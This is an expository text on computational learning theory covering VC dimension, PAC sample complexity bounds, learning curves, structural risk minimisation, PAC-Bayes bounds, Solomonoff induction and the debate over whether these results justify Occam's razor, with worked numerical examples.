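The proof is by induction on the number of instances, m. Setting aside the last instance leaves a list of the different labellings of the other m − 1. Each labelling in the list can be extended to the last instance with either one label or both, so the number of labellings of all m instances is the length of the list plus the number of labellings that extend both ways. The list can't contain every labelling of any set larger than d. The labellings that extend both ways can't contain every labelling of a set of size d, because adding the last instance would give a set of size d + 1 that the space could label in every way. So the count for m and d is at most the count for m − 1 and d plus the count for m − 1 and d − 1. The binomial sums satisfy the same rule with equality, so the bound follows.

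With d = 10 and 1,000 instances, the lemma allows about 2.7 × 10^23 labellings. Specifying one of them takes only 78 bits, compared with 1,000 bits for an unrestricted space. A learner that draws fitting hypotheses at random therefore averages at most 39 mistakes in its first 1,000 predictions. For larger m, this limit grows roughly as (d/2) log₂(m/d), so each tenfold increase in the data raises it by about the same amount.

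The total also limits the error at each stage. Haussler, Kearns and Schapire prove that when the instances are random draws from one source, the expected information from each new label never increases. The expected gain from the thousandth label therefore can't exceed the average so far, so the probability of a mistake on the thousandth instance is at most 39/1,000, or 3.9 per cent. They use a different argument to remove the logarithm and get a limit of 2d/m, or 2 per cent here. For a learner that takes a weighted vote of all the fitting hypotheses, the limit is d/m.

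These limits hold for every prior and every source of instances, so the actual error may be lower. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, in *Estimating Average-Case Learning Curves Using Bayesian, Statistical Physics and VC Dimension Methods*, calculated the error for flat boundaries through the origin, with all directions equally likely for both target and instances. Using assumptions standard in statistical physics, they found an error of about 0.62d/m for the random draw and 0.44d/m for the vote. The general limits are two to three times higher in this case, but they are also proportional to d/m.

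### Sudden transitions

The form is also wrong in other hypothesis spaces. A perceptron labels an input by the sign of a weighted sum of its components. *Learning Curves in Large Neural Networks* notes that perceptrons with continuously adjustable weights learn gradually. If every weight must be either +1 or −1, physicists' calculations show that accuracy suddenly jumps to 100%.

In *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, Haussler, Kearns and colleagues proved bounds that explain the jump. They group hypotheses with the same true error into "error shells". If a shell contains Q hypotheses with error e, then on average Q(1 − e)^m of them still fit after m examples. Adding up these averages for all shells above some error level gives an upper limit on the probability that any hypothesis with error above that level still fits.

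The standard argument is cruder because it treats every hypothesis with an error above the chosen level as if its error were exactly that. The difference shows up even with the 243 conjunctions. Suppose we want a 95 per cent chance that only the target remains. If we treat all 242 wrong conjunctions as having an error of 1/8, the smallest error among them, we need 64 examples. With the actual shells from the first table, 38 are enough.

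For the perceptron with N binary weights, the difference grows with N. There are C(N, j) hypotheses that differ from the target in j weights, and each has a true error of arccos(1 − 2j/N)/π if the inputs are equally likely to point in any direction. With 100 weights, getting one weight wrong gives an error of 6.4 per cent, and getting half of them wrong gives 50 per cent. So most hypotheses are far from the target, and even the few close to it are easy to rule out with examples.

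Whether a shell still contains hypotheses that fit all the examples depends on what physicists call its entropy and energy. The entropy is the logarithm of the shell's size. The energy grows with the error of the shell's hypotheses, and the bound multiplies it by the number of examples. Once this product exceeds the entropy, the shell probably contains no fitting hypotheses.

For large N, the bound on the error falls slowly at first as the number of examples per weight increases, from 50 per cent at one example per weight to 32 per cent at 1.4. At 1.448 it drops abruptly from about 25 per cent to zero. By then the examples have ruled out every hypothesis in the last of the large outer shells, and the smaller shells inside them are already empty.

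The bound guarantees that any learner that returns a fitting hypothesis has found the target by 1.448 examples per weight, but the learner may find it earlier. A non-rigorous calculation puts the jump for a randomly drawn fitting hypothesis at 1.245 examples per weight, and exhaustive computer searches with up to 32 weights agree with this. The jump can't come below one example per weight, because identifying one of 2^N equally likely targets takes N bits and each label gives at most one. With 100 weights, the bound comes to about 145 examples, while the standard argument gives a figure above 1,000.

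Whether a jump occurs can also depend on the target. Haussler and colleagues consider conjunctions over N binary features that can only require features to be 1, with all instances equally likely. If the target labels everything positive, each example rules out the remaining features that are 0 in it, about half of them. With a million features, at around 20 examples the learner goes from having learned almost nothing to knowing the target. If the target instead labels everything negative, the bound on the error declines slowly, with no jump.

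The jumps are also fragile. When the researchers removed the perceptrons closest to the target, leaving no perfect hypothesis in the space, the bound lost its jump once the lowest remaining error exceeded about 1.2 per cent. Noise in the inputs had a similar effect above about 2 per cent. The researchers describe their theory as a way of understanding learning curves rather than a practical tool, because computing the shells requires knowing the source of the instances and often the target too. The theory also applies mainly to finite spaces.

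### Three possible rates

In *A Theory of Universal Learning*, Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) studied how fast the best learner's expected error must eventually fall when the source is fixed and the number of examples, m, grows. They assumed that the hypothesis space contains the target, or at least hypotheses with errors as close to zero as one likes. They proved that, apart from trivial cases, every hypothesis space then falls into one of three classes, in which the best guaranteed rate is exponential, proportional to 1/m, or arbitrarily slow.

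Every finite space with at least three hypotheses is in the exponential class. For any source, there is a smallest nonzero error, so the probability that a wrong hypothesis survives falls exponentially. Infinite spaces can have different rates, as rules of the form "positive if x is at least t" show. If t can be any real number, wrong thresholds can be arbitrarily close to the target, and the best rate is 1/m. If x and t must be whole numbers, the nearest threshold with a nonzero error is a fixed distance away, and the rate is exponential. The space of all functions on the real line is in the third class. Some learner's error goes to zero for every source, but for any learner and any proposed rate, however slow, some source makes the learner slower than that rate.

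Bousquet and colleagues distinguish the classes using trees of questions about the target. Each question asks for the label of one instance, and the next question depends on the answer. In a Littlestone tree, every sequence of answers agrees with some hypothesis in the space. For thresholds on the real line, the questions can continue forever by asking about the middle of the remaining interval, since both answers are always possible. For thresholds on the whole numbers, one positive answer leaves only finitely many thresholds, so the questions must end along that branch. The rate is exponential exactly when there is no infinite Littlestone tree. For the slowest class, there is an infinite tree in which each question covers one more instance than the last and every combination of labels remains possible.

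A space can have an exponential rate even if no worst-case guarantee is possible. Suppose the instances are divided into separate blocks of size one, two, three and so on, and each hypothesis labels some of the instances in one block positive and everything else negative. The blocks have no maximum size, and the space can label any of them in every possible way, so its VC dimension is infinite. For any number of examples, some source uses a block too large for the learner to learn from that many. But for a fixed source, the first positive example identifies the block, and then only finitely many hypotheses remain.

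A learner sometimes has to choose carefully among the fitting hypotheses to reach the best rate. In some spaces where an exponential rate is possible, a learner that always returns a fitting hypothesis can be arbitrarily slow if it chooses badly. Bousquet and colleagues construct learners that train on several separate batches of examples and combine the results.

*Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* (2022) extends the classification by proving a three-way division for any fixed number of labels. When the space may contain no perfect hypothesis, the rates apply to excess error, which is the learner's error minus that of the best hypothesis in the space. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (2026) finds four possible rates: exponential, slightly slower than exponential, faster than 1/√m, and arbitrarily slow. For learners that simply minimise training error, *Universal rates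 of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025) finds only three: exponential, faster than 1/√m, and arbitrarily slow.

A rate describes how the error eventually falls, but its constants depend on the source, so a user can't work out from the rate alone how many examples to collect. For example, the space with one perfect hypothesis in a million has an exponential rate, but its average error after 15 examples is still 48 per cent.

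## How many examples does a hypothesis space need, and how large should it be?

A hypothesis whose true error exceeds ε still fits after m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). A finite hypothesis space H contains at most |H| hypotheses that bad. The probability that at least one of them still fits can't exceed the sum of their separate probabilities, so it is below |H|e^(−εm). If the designer will accept a probability of failure δ, it is therefore enough to have

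m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With this many examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every hypothesis in the version space has a true error of at most ε, so the learner can return any of them. The bound assumes that the labels are correct, the examples are drawn independently from a single distribution, and the target belongs to H. It holds for any such distribution and target.

The lecture slides *Computational Learning Theory* credit this bound to a 1988 article by the computer scientist David Haussler. Such a guarantee is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC, because the hypothesis is right to within ε with probability 1 − δ. Leslie Valiant introduced the idea in 1984. The number of examples the guarantee requires is called the sample complexity.

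### Three spaces over 20 binary features

Suppose instances have 20 binary features and the designer wants a true error of at most 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. The smallest of three possible spaces contains the 3^20 (about 3.5 billion) conjunctions of these features.

The second space contains rules in disjunctive normal form, or DNF. Each rule joins conjunctions, called terms, with "or", and labels an instance positive if the instance satisfies at least one term. If a term can have at most three conditions, there are 40 terms with one condition, 760 with two and 9,120 with three. A rule can include or omit each of these 9,920 terms, so there are at most 2^9,920 rules. The third space contains every function of the 20 features.

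| Hypothesis space | Number of hypotheses | ln\|H\| | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions | 3^20 | 22 | 250 |
| DNF, up to three conditions per term | 2^9,920 | 6,876 | 68,800 |
| All functions | 2^1,048,576 | 726,817 | 7.3 million |

The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the size of the hypothesis space, which is why 250 examples are enough for 3.5 billion conjunctions. Doubling a space adds (ln 2)/ε examples, or about seven here. Each bit of restriction that a designer builds in halves the space and so reduces the bound by the same amount, or by about 70 examples if the error has to be below 0.01. Cutting the risk of failure from one in 20 to one in a million adds only 108 examples to each figure in the table.

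The figure for all functions is larger than the number of instances, which is 2^20 or 1,048,576, but it is less than twice what the worst case requires. If every function is allowed, a fitting function can be wrong on every instance that the learner hasn't seen, so its error can be as high as the total probability of those instances. Because random examples often repeat, it takes about 2.4 million examples before the unseen instances make up only a tenth of the total, if all instances are equally likely. If the source instead produces one instance 73 per cent of the time and the others with equal probability, it takes about 3.9 million. A learner that tossed a coin for each unseen instance would still need about 1.2 million examples from that source to bring its expected error down to a tenth.

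So a learner needs the 7.3 million examples to memorise most of a table from random draws. Haussler's *Overview of the Probably Approximately Correct (PAC) Learning Framework* makes the general point that an unrestricted learner needs a number of examples proportional to the size of the instance space.

The figures also depend on the examples being random. According to the slides, a teacher who knows the target can identify any conjunction of 20 features with 21 examples. One or two positive examples show which features the target ignores, and a separate negative example confirms each remaining condition.

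### Infinite spaces and the VC dimension

For an infinite space, ln|H| is infinite and the bound is useless. One such space is the set of intervals on a line, where each hypothesis labels every number between two endpoints as positive. An interval can cover both of two points, either one alone, or neither, but no interval can cover the outer two of three points without the middle one. The VC dimension of the space is therefore 2.

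Sauer's lemma limits how many ways intervals can label a finite set, but the true error also depends on instances outside the training set. A proof that goes back to Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, after whom the dimension is named, solves this problem by using a hypothetical second set of m random examples.

Suppose an interval fits the first set but has a true error above ε. If m is at least 8/ε, this interval makes at least εm/2 mistakes on the second set with probability at least 1/2. Pair each example in the first set with one in the second, and toss a coin to decide whether to swap them. All 2m examples come from the same source, so swapping doesn't change the probabilities. But for any labelling with at least εm/2 mistakes, the chance that every mistake ends up in the second set is at most 2^(−εm/2). If the space can label 2m instances in L ways, the probability that such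 an interval exists is therefore at most 2L × 2^(−εm/2).

When the VC dimension is finite, L, the number of ways the hypothesis space can label 2m instances, grows only as a power of m. Since 2^(−εm/2) shrinks exponentially, the product of the two eventually becomes small as m increases. For example, intervals can label 2m instances in 2m² + m + 1 ways, so 484 examples are enough for an error of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence.

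Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989), in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, derived a formula for any space of VC dimension d. A learner that always returns a fitting hypothesis needs at most the larger of

(4/ε) log₂(2/δ) and (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε)

examples. They also proved that a guarantee covering every source and every target is possible only if the VC dimension is finite. The formula is simpler to use than the swapping argument but more cautious, and for intervals it gives 1,124 examples.

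An argument designed for intervals, which Blumer and colleagues present for rectangles, gives a much lower figure. The learner returns the shortest interval that contains all the positive examples. If at least one example falls in the stretch of probability ε/2 at each end of the target interval, the part of the target that the learner misses has probability less than ε. All m examples miss a given stretch with probability at most e^(−εm/2), and there are two stretches, so (2/ε) ln(2/δ) examples are enough. This comes to 74, about a fifteenth of the general figure, but the argument holds only for this learner and this space.

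The VC dimension can also give a better bound than counting hypotheses when the space is finite. Haussler's overview gives the example of rules that compare a weighted sum of n binary features with a threshold. Their VC dimension is n + 1, but the logarithm of the number of rules grows as n².

No learner can do much better than these bounds for every source. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016), which covers ordinary learners as well as quantum ones, proves this with d + 1 instances that the space can label in every possible way. One instance has probability 1 − 4ε, and the other d share the remaining 4ε equally. If coin tosses decide the labels of the d rare instances, a learner that has seen fewer than half of them is wrong on at least a quarter of them on average, so its expected error is at least ε. Only a fraction 4ε of the examples are rare instances, so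 seeing half of them takes at least about d/(8ε) examples. Including a separate term for confidence makes the lower bound proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/ε.

For decades, the best upper bound exceeded this lower bound by a factor of log(1/ε) in the term for d. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, closed the gap with a learner that matches the lower bound up to a constant. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) notes that a learner that must return a member of H can't always avoid the extra factor. It also lists later work on simpler methods that do avoid it, including a majority vote among three hypotheses.

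### When no hypothesis is perfect

If the space contains a perfect hypothesis, the learner can discard a candidate after a single mistake. Otherwise every hypothesis makes mistakes, and the learner has to compare error rates. The rate observed on m examples typically differs from the true error by up to about 1/(2√m), so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many examples. The sample complexity becomes proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/ε², where ε is now the difference between the learner's error and that of the best hypothesis in the space.

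For a finite space, a standard bound on the number of examples needed is 2(ln|H| + ln(2/δ))/ε². For the 20-feature conjunctions, this bound raises the number from 250 to about 5,130 when ε = 0.1, and from 2,500 to 513,000 when ε = 0.01. This case is simpler in one respect, because a learner that only minimises its training error achieves the best possible rate, up to a constant.

A space might contain no perfect hypothesis either because the labels are noisy or because the target lies outside the space. Ben-David and colleagues isolate the second case by assuming that every instance has one fixed label. They find that the number of examples needed depends on K, the largest number of instances on which two hypotheses in the space can disagree. This number still grows at least as fast as 1/ε² if K is infinite, as it is for intervals, but grows as 1/ε, apart from logarithmic factors, if K is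 finite. Their learner memorises the training labels and uses the hypothesis with the fewest training errors to label all other instances.

The improvement may not matter in practice, because the new bound also includes a factor of K^(1/3). Two conjunctions over 20 features can disagree on all 2^20 instances, as "feature 1 is 1" and "feature 1 is 0" do, so this factor can be about 100. In that case, ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is better only when ε is below about 3 per cent.

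### Haussler's measure of bias

Haussler (1986), in *Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning*, used the VC dimension to measure inductive bias. A learner's effective hypothesis space is the set of hypotheses it might return, given m examples of a target from a particular class. Haussler defined the learner's bias as the VC dimension of this effective space, so a lower number means a stronger bias. The measure covers preferences as well as restrictions, since a preference can stop the learner from ever returning some of its available hypotheses.

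Haussler compared two learners for conjunctions over n attributes. One returns the most specific conjunction that fits the training examples. Its effective space is the set of all conjunctions, which has a VC dimension of at most 2n. The resulting bound on the number of examples grows at least linearly with n.

The other learner returns a conjunction that fits the examples with as few conditions as possible. If the target has p conditions, this learner never returns a conjunction with more than p, because the target itself fits. Its effective space therefore has a VC dimension of at most 4p log₂(4p√n), a bound that grows only logarithmically with n. The designer doesn't have to know p in advance.

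The table shows the size of the difference for binary features, calculated from the finite-space bound. It lists how many examples are enough for an error of 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence when the target has three conditions.

| Binary features | Most specific conjunction | Shortest conjunction |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 250 | 122 |
| 1,000 | 11,000 | 240 |
| 1,000,000 | 11 million | 447 |

The preference for short conjunctions only slightly reduces the number of examples needed with 20 features, but reduces it by a factor of about 25,000 with a million. It helps only if the target is short, because if the target uses most of the features, the effective space is nearly as large as the full one.

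Haussler also proved that finding the shortest fitting conjunction is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that always succeeds. The task is equivalent to covering a set with as few of its given subsets as possible, because each condition rules out some negative examples and together the conditions must rule out all of them. A greedy method repeatedly adds the condition that rules out the most remaining negative examples. If the target has p conditions and there are m negative examples, this method finds a conjunction of at most about p ln m + 1 conditions, which is at most 21 when p is 3 and m is 1,000. With this method, the number of examples needed still grows only logarithmically with the number of attributes.

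Computation can also be a reason to choose a larger space. Haussler's overview considers threshold rules in which every weight must be 0 or 1. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can learn these rules if it must return one of them. An efficient algorithm can learn them if it may return a threshold rule with any weights. The larger space is easier to search, but the learner needs more examples to ensure that the rule it finds is accurate.

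### Which size is best?

These bounds favour small spaces, but a small space may contain no good hypothesis. The true error of the hypothesis a learner returns is the sum of the approximation error and the estimation error. The approximation error is the true error of the best hypothesis in the space, and the estimation error is how much the returned hypothesis's true error exceeds it. Enlarging the space can lower the approximation error and never raises it, but it usually raises the estimation error.

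Suppose the 20 features are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the target is "features 1 and 2 are both 1, or features 3 and 4 are both 1". This is a DNF rule with two terms, so the DNF space has zero approximation error. The best conjunction is "features 1 and 2 are both 1", which is wrong on 3/16 of the instances. The table shows the lowest true error that the finite-space bounds can guarantee with 95 per cent confidence.

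| Examples | Conjunctions | DNF, up to three conditions per term |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.41 | no guarantee |
| 10,000 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| 30,000 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 100,000 | 0.21 | 0.07 |

With fewer than about 30,000 examples, the space of conjunctions has the better guarantee, even though it excludes the target. As the data grows, the bound for the DNF rules keeps falling towards zero, but the error of a conjunction can't fall below 0.19. These are worst-case figures, so a real learner might do better with the DNF space well before 30,000 examples. Haussler warns in his overview that the basic PAC theory is not good for predicting learning curves, because its bounds must hold even for the least favourable target and source.

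A regression problem shows how the best size changes with the amount of data. Suppose the target curve is a sum of waves of increasing frequency, where the jth wave has a coefficient of 1/j. The learner estimates the first k coefficients from n noisy measurements and sets the rest to zero. Its hypothesis space contains all weighted sums of the first k waves.

The omitted waves contribute the sum of 1/j² over all j above k, which is about 1/k. This is the approximation error, measured as a squared error. If noise adds an average squared error of 1/n to each estimated coefficient, the estimation error is k/n. The total is about

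1/k + k/n.

The total is smallest when its two parts are equal, at k = √n, where it is 2/√n. The best k is 10 for 100 measurements and 100 for 10,000.

| Coefficients kept | Approximation error | Total error, n = 100 | Total error, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.363 | 0.334 |
| 10 | 0.1 | **0.2** | 0.101 |
| 30 | 0.033 | 0.333 | 0.036 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.01 | **0.02** |

Fitting 100 coefficients to 100 measurements, or 10 coefficients to 10,000, makes the error about five times as large as it need be. Nearly all the error comes from fitting noise in the first case and from the omitted waves in the second. Collecting 100 times as much data while keeping k at 10 only halves the error, from 0.2 to 0.101. Increasing k to 100 as well reduces the error tenfold, to 0.02.

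The best size depends on the noise and the target as well as the amount of data. If the noise variance were four times as large, the best k would be half as large. If the coefficients shrank faster, so that the omitted waves contributed 1/k² instead of 1/k, the best k for 10,000 measurements would be about 27 instead of 100. The designer therefore has to know something about the target or estimate it from data. The formula stops applying when a model has far more adjustable numbers than examples, because its error can then fall again, an effect called double descent.

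### The case for simple spaces

In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg uses these bounds to build what he calls the core argument for simplicity, without assuming that the world is simple. A user wants a guarantee that the learner will find nearly the best hypothesis in its space. This guarantee is possible only if the VC dimension is finite, and for a given number of examples, it is stronger when the dimension is lower. The user therefore has a reason to express what they know about the task as a space with the lowest VC dimension that this knowledge allows.

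Judea Pearl pointed out in 1978 that a bound of this kind depends on the number of hypotheses in the space, not on how simple each one is, so a small set of very complicated rules would have the same guarantee as an equally small set of simple ones. The VC dimension also doesn't always match the number of adjustable parameters. The rules that label a number x by the sign of sin(αx) have only one parameter, α, but their VC dimension is infinite, because for any m there are m numbers that can be labeled in every possible way by varying α.

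Taken to its limit, the argument would lead to a space with a single hypothesis, which has a VC dimension of 0 and leaves nothing to learn. Sterkenburg answers that prior knowledge stops the user from going that far, since someone who already knew which hypothesis to use would have no learning problem.

But the theory can't determine which of the many small spaces to choose, as the example of the lines and the cubics showed. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos made this objection in 1999, and Sterkenburg accepts it. The bounds cover only the estimation error, and the approximation error depends on whether the user's knowledge of the task is correct. For the DNF target above, a space containing only "features 5 and 6 are both 1" and a space containing only "features 1 and 2 are both 1" both have no estimation error, but the first hypothesis has a true error of 15/32 and the second 6/32.

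Sterkenburg stresses another advantage of a small space in a 2026 sequel, also titled *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*. When the VC dimension is low compared with the number of examples, the training error of every hypothesis is probably close to its true error. If the space contains no good hypothesis, the training error will therefore probably be high, and the user can try another space. With a learner that can fit any labels, the training error can be low even when the true error is high.

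Sterkenburg also concedes in the sequel that knowledge of a task is often too weak to justify a small space, and that designers of deep neural networks usually start with rich, general-purpose models. He therefore turns to structural risk minimisation, which ranks many spaces in advance and balances training error against a penalty for larger spaces.

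## Can a learner keep a large space and merely prefer some hypotheses?

A learner can keep every hypothesis in a large space and still have a guarantee if the designer ranks the hypotheses before seeing the data. The guarantee is stronger for hypotheses near the top of the ranking.

Suppose the labels are correct and the designer gives each hypothesis h a weight p(h), with all the weights adding up to at most 1. The finite-space bound in effect divided the permitted probability of failure, δ, equally among the hypotheses. The weighted version gives each one a share p(h)δ. As before, a hypothesis with a true error above ε fits m random examples with probability less than e^(−εm). This is no more than its share once

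m ≥ (ln(1/p(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

The shares add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis that fits the data has a true error of at most (ln(1/p(h)) + ln(1/δ))/m. Equal weights of 1/|H| give the earlier bound, but the weighted bound also works for an infinite space if its members can be listed.

### The price of a bit

The designer can base the weights on the length of each hypothesis's description in some language. If no description is the beginning of another, a hypothesis with an L-bit description can have the weight 2^(−L), which is the probability that a series of fair coin tosses starts with that description. A series can start with at most one description, so the weights can't add up to more than 1.

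For a true error of 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence, a rule that fits the data needs about 169 examples if its description is 20 bits long and about 1,416 if it is 200 bits long. Each extra bit adds (ln 2)/ε, or about seven, examples to the requirement.

The DNF rules over 20 features show how much a ranking can reduce the number of examples needed. There were 9,920 possible terms, so 14 bits are enough to name one. With one more bit per term to say whether another follows, a rule with k terms takes 15k bits, so the target "features 1 and 2 are both 1, or features 3 and 4 are both 1" takes 30. Like Haussler's learner for short conjunctions, a learner that returns the shortest rule fitting the examples never returns one longer than the target. It therefore needs only 238 examples, compared with 68,800 for the same space with equal weights.

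The ranking improves the guarantee only for rules with up to 661 terms and weakens it for longer ones. A typical rule in the space has nearly 5,000 terms and now needs about 516,000 examples. No choice of weights can improve the guarantee for some rules without weakening it for others, because the weights have a fixed total. At most one rule in 1,024 can save ten bits or more compared with equal weights.

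The designer also has to choose the weights before seeing the data. A designer who waited could give a weight of 1 to any rule that happened to fit, and the formula would then require only 30 examples. But the proof would no longer apply, because it treats p(h) as fixed while the examples vary.

### Occam learning

Blumer and colleagues' *Occam's razor* (1987) showed that if a polynomial-time method can always find a hypothesis that fits the observations and has close to the shortest possible description, there is a polynomial-time PAC learner. Not needing the shortest one matters for classes such as conjunctions, where finding it is NP-hard.

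In the standard definition, instances have n features and the target has a description of s bits. An Occam algorithm returns a fitting hypothesis with a description of at most (ns)^α m^β bits, where α ≥ 0 and β < 1 are constants. Up to a constant factor, the number of examples that suffices is

(1/ε) ln(1/δ) + ((ns)^α/ε)^(1/(1−β)).

The condition β < 1 means that the description grows more slowly than the number of examples, m. Suppose an algorithm's descriptions can be as long as 100√m bits, and the learner needs about seven examples per bit. It has enough at around 480,500 examples, when the description has at most 69,300 bits. A lookup table stores at least one bit per label, so it never reaches seven examples per bit. The greedy method for finding short conjunctions is an Occam algorithm, since the length of its output grows only with the logarithm of m.

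Board and Pitt proved a partial converse in 1990. In some classes of rules, such as decision trees, a rule can be changed to include a list of exceptions without becoming much longer. For these classes, a PAC learner can be turned into an Occam algorithm by running it on the data and then listing as exceptions the few examples that its hypothesis gets wrong. In Board and Pitt's version, the length of the resulting hypothesis depended on δ. *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail, 2023) removed this dependence.

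### Structural risk minimisation

If labels may be wrong, a learner has to weigh its preferences against training errors. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proposed structural risk minimisation for this in 1974. The designer chooses a series of spaces H₁, H₂ and so on, where Hₙ has a finite VC dimension dₙ and a weight w(n). The weights again add up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the training error and true error of every hypothesis in every Hₙ differ by at most

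penalty(n) = c √((dₙ + ln(1/w(n)) + ln(1/δ)) / m),

where c is a constant. The learner returns the hypothesis with the lowest sum of training error and penalty. Its true error is then at most the smallest value, over every n and every h in Hₙ, of the true error of h plus twice penalty(n).

Together, the spaces can have an infinite VC dimension, as polynomials of all degrees do. A learner that only minimises training error then has no such guarantee. The 2026 *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* proves this using sources whose labels agree with a reference hypothesis only two-thirds of the time. The learner also fits the labels that disagree. For any large enough training set size, there is such a source on which the learner's true error exceeds the reference's by at least 1/48, with probability above 1/45.

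For finite spaces, the penalty can be √((ln|Hₙ| + ln(1/w(n)) + ln(2/δ)) / 2m). Suppose the designer gives the conjunctions and the DNF rules over 20 features a weight of 1/2 each, and the target is the two-term rule above. The learner returns a conjunction until it has about 86,000 examples and a DNF rule after that. In the earlier comparison, the DNF guarantee caught up at 30,000 examples. The learner switches later here because this penalty allows for noisy labels even when there are none.

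### Minimum description length

With a finer ranking, the learner can switch much earlier. If each hypothesis is its own space, its penalty depends only on its weight, and for an L-bit description it is √((L ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / 2m). With probability at least 1 − δ, no hypothesis has a true error above its training error plus this penalty. In the language with 15 bits per term, this sum becomes lower for the two-term target than for the best conjunction at about 20 examples, assuming the conjunction's training error is close to its true error of 3/16.

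Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook calls this rule minimum description length, or MDL. But *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* notes that it is only loosely related to the methods that usually go by that name. In its basic form, standard MDL minimises the total length of a two-part message,

L(h) + L(labels given h),

where the first part describes a hypothesis and the second corrects its mistakes.

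The two versions can select different rules. Suppose a 30-bit rule makes 50 mistakes on 1,000 examples and a 100-bit rule makes 20. Identifying the mistakes takes about 282 bits for the shorter rule and 138 for the longer one. Adding the length of each rule gives totals of about 312 and 238 bits, so standard MDL selects the longer rule. With δ = 0.05, the penalised errors are 0.16 for the shorter rule and 0.21 for the longer one, so the textbook's version selects the shorter rule.

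### PAC-Bayes bounds

So far a hypothesis has had to earn trust on its own weight. PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in 1999, let many similar hypotheses pool theirs. The designer fixes a prior π over the hypotheses. After seeing the data, the learner chooses another distribution, ρ, and draws a hypothesis from it at random. Ebtekar and colleagues give a version due to Olivier Catoni. For error rates, it guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that, for every ρ, the average true error exceeds the average training error by at most

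λ/(8m) + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)) / λ.

The designer must fix λ in advance. KL(ρ‖π) is the average, over hypotheses drawn from ρ, of the logarithm of the ratio of ρ's weight to π's. If ρ puts all its weight on one hypothesis h, this is ln(1/p(h)), the same penalty as before. If ρ is the prior restricted to a set of hypotheses with total prior weight P, the penalty is ln(1/P).

Suppose each hypothesis has a 200-bit description, and 2^180 of them fit the data. Their total weight is 2^(−20), so a learner that draws one of them at random incurs a penalty of 20 bits instead of 200. With 1,000 examples, 95 per cent confidence and the best λ for each case, the permitted gap is 0.09 for the random draw and 0.27 for a single hypothesis. Counting the hypotheses together is useful for neural networks, where a great many parameter settings can fit the same data.

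### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff's 1964 proposal takes the preference for short descriptions to its limit by including every computer program in the hypothesis space. The predictor sees a sequence of bits one at a time and, before each bit, gives a probability to each possible value. The loss on a bit is −log₂ of the probability the predictor gave to the value that occurred, so a confident mistake produces a large loss.

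Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, sets out the guarantee for any weighted mixture of predictors. Let νᵢ(x) be the probability that predictor i gives to a whole sequence x, and let wᵢ be its weight. The mixture gives x the probability ξ(x) = Σ wᵢνᵢ(x), which can't be less than any single term wᵢνᵢ(x). Taking logarithms,

total loss of the mixture − total loss of predictor i ≤ log₂(1/wᵢ).

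If a predictor with an L-bit program has weight 2^(−L), the mixture's total loss is at most L bits more than that predictor's on any sequence, however long. For a 200-bit program, the extra loss over a million predictions averages at most 0.0002 bits per prediction. If that program predicts every bit correctly and with certainty, the mixture gives the correct bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 200 times, because each such case adds at least one bit of loss.

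Nobody can run this predictor, because some programs never produce their next bit and no general method can identify them all. Hilary Putnam published an argument in 1963 that no computable substitute can succeed on every computable sequence. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never learns it.

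A program can produce estimates that converge to Solomonoff's predictions, but no general method can tell how close the current estimate is. Sterkenburg points out that anyone who stops at a computable estimate loses the universal guarantee.

### What a change of language costs

Description lengths depend on the language. Suppose language B can run programs written in language A with the help of a c-bit interpreter. Then

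length in B ≤ length in A + c

for every hypothesis. This result, the invariance theorem, is the usual reason for treating the choice of language as unimportant. In Solomonoff's bound, the change adds at most c bits to the total loss. In the weighted bound with ε = 0.1, it adds about 7c examples. A 1,000-bit interpreter costs about 6,900 examples and a 100-kilobyte one about 5.5 million.

The constant doesn't grow with the data, so for two fixed languages, the description lengths per bit of an ever longer sequence converge to the same value. But Sterkenburg warns that the constant still isn't harmless, because for a given sequence, a suitable choice of languages can make the two lengths differ by any amount.

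For example, the DNF language could be changed so that each description stands for its old rule with the answers reversed whenever an instance has an odd number of 1s. The 30-bit description that used to stand for the two-term target would then stand for a rule that few people would call simple, but the bound would still be 238 examples. Adding one bit to indicate whether the answers are reversed would give both rules 31-bit descriptions and raise the bound for each by seven examples.

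### The dispute over Occam's razor

People often take these results to justify Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail and Louis, 2025) observes that key passages in the original papers could give that impression, at least for learning from correctly labelled, independent examples. The note *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) disputes that such results explain or prove the razor.

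The reversed language supports the critic. Pearl's point about small spaces applies to weights too, since the proofs limit how many hypotheses can have large weights but not which ones. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David conclude in their textbook that there is "no inherent generalizability difference between hypotheses". The philosopher John Norton goes further and holds that talk of simplicity stands in for particular facts about the subject. On this view, preferring low-degree curves works only when they correspond to the stronger or more probable processes.

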